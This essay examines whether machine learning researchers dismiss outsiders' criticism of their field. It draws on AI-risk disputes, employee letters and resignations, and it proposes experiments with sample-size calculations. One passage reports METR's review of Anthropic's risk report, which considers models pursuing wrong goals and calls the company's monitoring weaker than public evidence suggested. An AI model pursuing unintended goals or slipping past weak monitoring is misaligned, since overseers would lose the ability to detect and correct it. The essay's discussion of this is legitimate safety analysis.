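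He also published some of the fellows' comments. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reports that one fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and "the 'Donald Trump' of AI". This is what one would expect from the intergroup sensitivity effect, since the fellow attacked an outsider's motives rather than his argument. The fellow was anonymous, so had no need to impress colleagues.

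In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

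Etzioni answered courteously. He apologised for printing the comparison with Trump and said Bostrom had already accepted an apology from him. He still disagreed with much of the argument. Russell, an insider, thus got a politer reception than Bostrom for much the same view, but so did Allan Dafoe, a political scientist. Etzioni had also just had to defend an article that two professors had publicly criticised in detail, which may have made him more careful.

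Etzioni also did not treat all outsiders who warned about AI alike. He told Inverse that Musk was "irresponsible, disingenuous", but he admired the work of Bostrom's institute. He seems to have distinguished someone who studied the subject from someone who made alarming remarks about it.

### An insider's book that changed little

Russell wrote the leading textbook on AI, so few people could call him ignorant of it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that AI was a reason to worry. The rationalist blog Slate Star Codex valued the book partly because he had written it. The blog's *Book Review* (2020) called it "crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Rationalists evidently expected Russell's standing to persuade people whom their own arguments had not persuaded.

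In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says that he read the book before publication and understood its argument, but at first still believed that AI research was on a good path. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to frighten anyone.

ChatGPT changed his mind. At first he looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him, and GPT-4 reasoned clearly better. He then cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years and began to read more about safety. He had heard the argument from a respected colleague in 2019 but acted on it only after he saw a machine that made it plausible.

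Bengio also thinks that researchers find the argument painful. If it is right, people who thought they were doing good may have helped build something terrible, so they look for reasons to put it aside. This resembles social identity theory's account of defensiveness, but it doesn't depend on who delivers the message. Russell's book threatened Bengio's view of his own work as much as Bostrom's would have.

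### Hinton and Bengio as critics

In May 2023 Hinton left Google so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reports that Bengio told the Associated Press he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. The two had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with LeCun, and they are as clearly insiders as anyone in machine learning.

Many researchers agreed with them or had already begun to worry. That month, leading scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Field also cites a large survey of NeurIPS authors, in which about 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

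Others were as dismissive of these warnings as they had been of those from outsiders. François Chollet, who had complained in 2018 that his own field relied on "magic spells", said that "Existential risk has always been a good story". Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, compared the warnings to "religious fervor" and said they had no basis in evidence. Low (2023) quotes both remarks. Neither person names Hinton in that passage, but his warning was the best known at the time.

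Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain, made the harshest accusation. In the autumn he said that large technology companies were "lying" about some risks of AI to bring in regulation that would shut out competitors. VentureBeat reports that Hinton answered him on X. The accusation fit Hinton poorly because he had given up his job at one of those companies.

LeCun said he wouldn't use the word "lying". He thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and accused them of a "superiority complex" for trusting themselves, but not the public, with AI. He also posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, and wrote that people can disagree about important things and remain good friends.

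LeCun had been much less generous to Marcus, whom he told to stop making a career of criticism. VentureBeat notes that Hinton and LeCun had both argued against Marcus a year earlier. The intergroup sensitivity effect predicts that LeCun would be kinder to Hinton and Bengio than to Marcus, but he had known Hinton and Bengio for decades, and most people are kinder to their friends. Hinton and Bengio were also worried because deep learning works extremely well, whereas Marcus denied that it would work well enough.

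Ng's accusation fits the effect less well, because he questioned the motives of people inside his own field. He may have been dividing the field into small developers and academics on one side and large companies on the other. Someone who leads a laboratory at a large company is an insider to machine learning but an outsider to people who want to publish their models freely.

### The rationalists' separate world

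Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from building it. Hinton and Bengio gave a similar warning with much less certainty.

That difference matters to insiders who are worried. Bengio wrote in 2023 that neither certainty about coming doom nor ridiculing the danger as science fiction was compatible with an open mind. A researcher who shares his view might reject the book's confidence without caring that its authors have spent little of their careers in academic machine learning.

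Researchers also had older reasons for distrusting rationalists. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Whittaker made a similar comparison in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio were also giving the warning, so critics seem to have applied the religious label to the argument as well as to its first advocates.

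The rationalists did much of their work away from universities. They published on LessWrong, where technical posts appeared beside posts about transhumanism, and on the Alignment Forum, which was more selective. The forum's moderators say that working on alignment for a living isn't enough to earn membership. Some claims on LessWrong were strange to outsiders, such as the idea that AI systems might base decisions on what other, imagined AI systems would do. Krueger wrote that such claims led some established researchers to place the site's users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel sure of themselves.

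In 2023 Krueger also listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave speed as another reason. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world".

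The separation between academics and rationalists could explain the poor reception without much defensiveness on the academics' part. Academics use peer review to decide what to read. If they ignore everything that hasn't been through it, they will ignore most rationalist writing, just as they would ignore a colleague's blog. Hobbhahn noticed in 2022 that doctoral students tended to take papers seriously, even unreviewed ones, but not blog posts.

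The separation also deprived rationalists of criticism that could have improved their work. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. After academics pointed Hobbhahn to research on problems he cared about, he admitted that the safety community sometimes repeats existing work. An academic who rejects a paper for this reason isn't rejecting it because of the author's group.

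But the rationalists may have withdrawn partly because academics dismissed them. A student who expects reviewers to laugh at a paper on alignment has little reason to submit one, and Hobbhahn found that doctoral students saw safety research as a risk to their careers. Academics could then fault the rationalists for avoiding review, while the rationalists could fault academics for not listening. It is hard to say now how much of the academics' original coolness was a reaction to who the rationalists were rather than to what they had written.

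The gap has since narrowed. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Many rationalists now work at AI companies, where they count as insiders.

### Rival companies

Complaints about what AI companies do are easier to check than predictions about superintelligence. In July 2025, Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing safety test results. According to TechCrunch, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless".

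Barak and Marks were complaining about bad practice as insiders in machine learning, but they were outsiders to xAI's employees because they worked for competitors with an obvious interest in making Grok look bad. Barak seems to have expected this suspicion. He said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a rival, and he praised xAI's scientists and engineers. Marks admitted faults in his own company's practices, which resembles the balanced criticism that helped outsiders in the 2008 experiment.

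Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That answered part of the complaint, but xAI had not published the results. In August it published a document describing its safety tests. The criticism may have sped up publication, or xAI may have planned to publish the document anyway.

### Employees who speak in public

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Less than two months later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed his call.

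In an earlier letter, published in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an outside organisation, Bengio and other signatories asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The leading companies didn't pause. The 2026 letter received a warmer response, but this may not be because its signatories belonged to the companies. They asked a government to help develop tools rather than asking companies to stop work, and AI had become far more capable since 2023.

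In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined from OpenAI that summer. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, though he didn't call it fake, and that he said private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

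Coxon had bypassed his colleagues and addressed the public just before Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. Several prominent colleagues agreed with him, although one might have expected hostility from experiments in which threat and an audience of outsiders have each removed the better reception that insiders' criticism usually gets. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

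According to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Anthropic's official statement was less supportive and praised the company's safeguards.

These replies don't refute the experiments. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so they had a professional reason to welcome the complaint, and colleagues who resented it may have kept quiet. Coxon was also repeating what people at Anthropic already believed, so these colleagues risked little inside the company by agreeing about the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Amodei had earlier put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

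Coxon and Amodei agreed less about what to do. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo considers Amodei's agreement a way of keeping control. But Amodei could equally agree about the problem and honestly disagree about the remedy, as many people do.

Hubinger's support also makes it harder to separate researchers from rationalists, because he worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. When a senior researcher at a leading company says that AI could kill everyone, the field may have accepted the rationalists' warning, or the companies may only have hired people who already believed it.

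### A critic with access

AI companies sometimes let outsiders look for faults. On 20 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a review of part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low.

METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had also given METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

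Anthropic can't tell METR that it hasn't seen the evidence, a reply it could have given a journalist who wrote that its monitoring looked weak. METR's reviewers also work in the same field as Anthropic, though outside the company. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI laboratories, so Anthropic's staff probably see them as colleagues who work elsewhere.

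Anthropic chose to show METR its evidence, and a company confident enough to do this may be less defensive than most. The arrangement also shows one way for outside critics to address the usual suspicion that they are hostile or ignorant. Readers can see that Anthropic trusted METR with confidential material, and that METR agreed with the company's main conclusion before explaining why the argument for it was weak.

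## Whether the effect explains the field's reactions

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned machine learning researchers to read the same criticism of their field under either an insider's name or an outsider's. Without one, nobody can say whether the intergroup sensitivity effect exists in this field or how large it is. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* comes closest, but the insiders and outsiders in it had written different texts. Tao and Varshney studied who the insiders and outsiders are, not how researchers react to them.

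Such an experiment is feasible because similar ones exist. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes one in which novice reviewers, who thought they were only taking part in the selection of reviewers for ICML, judged 19 machine learning papers. Some of them learned that a paper was a resubmission, and knowing this made them judge it less favourably. A small detail about a text's history can therefore change how people in this field judge it.

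### Tests on other experts

The best substitute is a study of economists. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream scholar, or no one. Replacing the mainstream name with the less mainstream one lowered agreement by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and the drop was largest for the statement most critical of mainstream economics. Yet 82% of participants said that people should reject an argument only because of its substance.

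Most of the less mainstream scholars were still economists, so they were outsiders to a school of thought but not to the profession. Three came from other disciplines. Economists agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to the philosopher Michael Sandel or the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer instead of an economist, but they agreed about as much when it was attributed to Freud as when it was attributed to Hayek.

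Removing the name lowered agreement even more, by 0.35 standard deviations. The economists therefore agreed more when they saw a less mainstream name than when they saw no name, which suggests that they were rewarding famous insiders at least as much as punishing outsiders.

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues found no preference for insiders. They had 277 medical school faculty members score research proposals, then showed most participants invented scores attributed to reviewers in their own discipline or another one. Participants changed their own scores in 48.1% of cases when the other reviewers shared their discipline and in 46.1% when they didn't. The margin of error on this difference is about ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a small preference. The scores also concerned somebody else's proposal, so a biologist had no reason to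 take a data scientist's low score as an attack on biology.

Hornsey and colleagues studied how people respond to criticism from newcomers. According to PsyBlog, 187 health professionals read the same criticisms of their hospital, supposedly from someone who had worked there for either three weeks or 18 years. They were more resistant to the newcomer, even though that person was also an employee.

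Machine learning researchers, like other experts, probably care who is criticizing them. But none of these experiments clearly tested how members of a scientific profession respond to an outsider's criticism of that profession, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be in machine learning.

### How much a small effect could explain

If the effect in machine learning is 0.3 standard deviations, a typical size for other groups, the average researcher would be only slightly more annoyed by a journalist than by a colleague with the same complaint. But the angriest people start the quarrels, and a small shift in average annoyance has a proportionally larger effect on the number of very angry people.

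If annoyance follows a bell curve, and researchers reply furiously only when their annoyance is at least two standard deviations above the average for the colleague's complaint, about 23 in 1,000 would reply furiously to the colleague and 45 in 1,000 to the journalist. A small effect could therefore nearly double the number of furious replies, though about half of the people attacking the journalist would have attacked the colleague too.

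### Other explanations

Outsiders differ from insiders in several ways besides membership, and any of them could provoke hostility.

| Why outsiders might do worse | What should happen if this is the whole reason |
|---|---|
| They know less | An outsider who has trained models does as well as an equally experienced insider |
| They make different claims | The gap disappears when both make the same claim |
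| They are ruder | A polite outsider does as well as a polite insider, and a rude insider as badly as a rude outsider |
| They ask for costlier changes | An insider who asks for the same change gets the same reception |
| They have lower status | An unknown insider does as badly as an unknown outsider, and a famous outsider as well as a famous insider |

If membership itself matters, some gap should remain in all of these comparisons.

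The disputes in machine learning give each explanation some support. LeCun and Marcus recommended different remedies. Ethicists and journalists often make moral accusations, and people in the workplace research took these worse than complaints about competence, regardless of who made them. Tone matters too, since Ireland and colleagues found that outsiders were received better when they began with praise. The demands also differed in size, with the 2023 open letter asking for much more than the employees' letter of 2026.

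Status affects how researchers treat one another even within the field. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found a strong institutional bias in ICLR's acceptance decisions on papers submitted between 2017 and 2020, even after controlling for quality. An ethicist from a little-known college might therefore get a cool reception because of the college's status, as a machine learning researcher from there might.

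But knowledge and status are not always separate from group membership. If researchers dismiss a journalist's criticism because they assume journalists know nothing about machine learning, they will give her ignorance as their reason, but the cause is still her membership of another group. Ignorance is a rival explanation only if she actually knows less.

### When it is reasonable to discount an outsider

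A researcher can't check every complaint, and the identity of the person making it can be useful evidence. Suppose she starts by giving a complaint about a paper an even chance of being right. She has found that colleagues make such complaints about 60% of the papers that deserve them and 20% of those that don't. For journalists, she thinks the figures are 60% and 40%. Bayes' rule then tells her how likely each complaint is to be right:

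Colleague: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

Journalist: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%

She believes the colleague more, which is fair if her figures are accurate. But the difference should shrink as she learns more. If the journalist has spent a year training models, the figures for journalists in general no longer fit him well. If he names five experiments and she checks them herself, his profession should hardly matter.

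The laboratory results look like bias because people who used group membership only as a rough guide to reliability should have responded to a critic's experience and arguments. Hornsey and Imani found that experience of Australia didn't help foreign critics, and *Shooting the messenger* found that better arguments didn't detectably help outsiders. Doubts about a critic's knowledge are also no reason to think that the critic is malicious.

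However, a fair reader might trust an insider's criticism more even if the outsider knows just as much. Researchers who criticise their own field speak against their interests, so they probably believe what they say. Their praise is less convincing because it serves those interests. Such a reader would prefer criticism from insiders and praise from outsiders. The European American students in *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* had these preferences, though perhaps because they wanted to respond without prejudice. Including praise in an experiment can therefore rule out a general dislike of outsiders, but it can't rule out this reasoning.

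Javdani and Chang tried to separate bias from fair reasoning by looking at the economists' politics. The less mainstream scholars were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones. Their names lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and by 0.36 among those on the far right. Javdani and Chang argue that if the mainstream scholars were simply more reliable, the drop shouldn't depend on the reader's politics. This is good evidence that politics affected the judgments, but not quite proof of bias, because economists on the right may sincerely believe, perhaps from experience, that left-wing colleagues do weaker work.

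A similar check would be possible in machine learning. Suppose that putting a rationalist's name on a complaint about sloppy experiments lowered agreement only among researchers who dismiss the dangers of AI. Those researchers would probably be reacting to which side they thought the writer was on, not to how much they thought the writer knew about experiments.

### Which quarrels people remember

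The cases of Marcus, Gebru and Rahimi are well known because people argued about them in public. When a statistician emails a research group about a mistake, the only trace may be a corrected table if the group fixes it, and there is no trace if the group ignores the email.

Selective press coverage can make a field look biased against outsiders when it isn't. Suppose insiders and outsiders each make 100 complaints, and ten from each group lead to a quarrel. Reporters cover six of the quarrels with outsiders but only two of those among insiders, because a fight between professions makes a better story. Anyone who collects cases from the press will then think the field is three times as hostile to outsiders as to insiders, although it treated both alike.

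Insiders also make much of their criticism in peer review, where few people see the reaction and newspapers seldom report it. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that authors at NeurIPS 2022 judged reviews more favourably when the reviewer had recommended accepting their paper, even after allowing for the length and quality of the review. Most reviewers there are machine learning researchers themselves, so this defensiveness has little to do with outsiders.

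The record may also overrepresent hostile reactions, because an outsider who is insulted can write about the insult, while one who gets a friendly answer may move on to another subject.

### An experiment on machine learning researchers

A direct test would need two short texts, one saying that machine learning researchers claim more than their experiments support and the other praising them for careful work. Each participant would read one text, attributed at random to a machine learning researcher, an ethicist, a rationalist or a journalist. Participants would say how far they agreed and whether they thought the writer wanted to help the field. They could then write a rebuttal, and the experimenters would record how long each participant spent on it.

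Both texts should say "machine learning researchers" rather than "we" or "they", because either pronoun would remind readers of the writer's group. The texts should also be the same length, since Goldberg and colleagues found that people at NeurIPS rated reviews more highly when the experimenters had padded them with useless material.

The writers should be invented. Javdani and Chang used real scholars, which made the attributions convincing, but reactions to a text under Marcus's name would partly reflect what researchers think of Marcus. The invented writers should be equally senior and have equal experience of training models. The ethicist should have no machine learning publications, or many participants would reasonably see the ethicist as an insider. If the experimenters could run more versions, they could leave out the writers' experience in some of them to find out how much of any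 gap comes from participants assuming that the outsider is ignorant.

Time spent on a rebuttal is a more meaningful measure if participants have something else they would rather do. The experimenters could give them ten minutes and let them spend any time left over on an interview with a researcher they admire, much as the students in Konstanz could watch a cartoon.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that the experimenters hope to detect. A common rule is

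People per group ≈ 16 / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d at the usual 5% level of significance. The 16 is a rounded version of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 provides the 80% chance. In the poster experiments by Adelman and Verkuyten, the effect on agreement was 0.36 in the first study and 0.26 in the second. For effects of those sizes, the rule gives:

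16 / 0.36² ≈ 123 people per group

16 / 0.26² ≈ 237 people per group

Their second study had about 202 people per group, and they describe its power as weak. Thürmer and McCrea say the same of most of the classic experiments on the effect, so copying the early studies' sample sizes would be unwise.

Testing the four versions of the critical text would take about 490 people in total to detect the larger effect and 950 to detect the smaller one. These totals are enough to compare the machine learning researcher with one kind of outsider. Comparing the researcher with all three kinds makes a false positive more likely, and a cut-off strict enough to correct for this raises the 16 in the sample-size formula to about 21.

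Comparing the gap for criticism with the gap for praise takes still more people, because the experimenters have to subtract one uncertain difference from another. This doubles the variance, so the 16 becomes 32:

32 / 0.36² ≈ 247 people per group

32 / 0.26² ≈ 473 people per group

With eight groups, the experiment needs about 2,000 or 3,800 people in total, assuming that readers like praise equally well from anyone. If readers also like praise less from outsiders, and the drop is half as large as for criticism, the difference between the two gaps is halved and the experiment needs four times as many people.

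An experiment with 2,000 people would not be unusually large for research on this effect, since Thürmer and McCrea report one with 1,459. But most studies of the effect can recruit students or members of the public, while a study of this field would need machine learning researchers. Field's survey of machine learning researchers got 111 responses from 1,090 emails, and at that rate 3,800 participants would take about 37,000 invitations.

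Conference organisers could probably reach enough people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and organisers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, though some people may have sent in several because there was a questionnaire for every review. The experimenters could also show each participant a series of texts with different names, as Javdani and Chang did. This would take fewer people but give each of them more chances to guess the experiment's purpose.

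If the researchers treated all four critics alike, the field's quarrels with outsiders would probably have other causes. A clear difference in treatment would show that the effect exists among the participants, but not that it caused anything LeCun said to Marcus.

### A cheaper study of existing records

Someone with less money could study replies that researchers have already written. They would have to choose the critiques by a rule that ignores the reaction, such as taking every public critique of one conference's papers, to avoid picking only the famous quarrels. They would then pair each outsider's critique with an insider's that made nearly the same claim, in a similar tone and at about the same time. Good matches would be rare, since even Marcus's and LeCun's claims only partly match.

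Two people would then code each reply independently, with the critics' names and professions hidden. They would note whether the reply answered the argument, conceded anything or attacked the critic. Critiques that got no reply should stay in the sample, because indifference is also a reaction.

In one of the word-puzzle experiments, 13% of students attacked the insider and 26% attacked the outsider. A study would need about 140 critiques from insiders and 140 from outsiders to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

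A change in a website's or conference's rules could make matching unnecessary. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023) describes a study that used ICLR's decision to start hiding authors' names from reviewers. By comparing the years before and after the change, it found a bias in favour of authors from top-ranked institutions. The same method would work for critics if a site where people discuss machine learning papers began to hide who had written each comment. Suppose that hostile replies to outsiders then fell from 30% to 20%, and hostile replies to insiders fell from 20% to 18%:

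(30 − 20) − (20 − 18) = 8 percentage points

Those 8 points would be an estimate of the extra hostility outsiders met because readers knew who they were. The estimate would be too low if readers could still guess that an unnamed commenter was an outsider, which may be easy when a philosopher comments on a machine learning paper.
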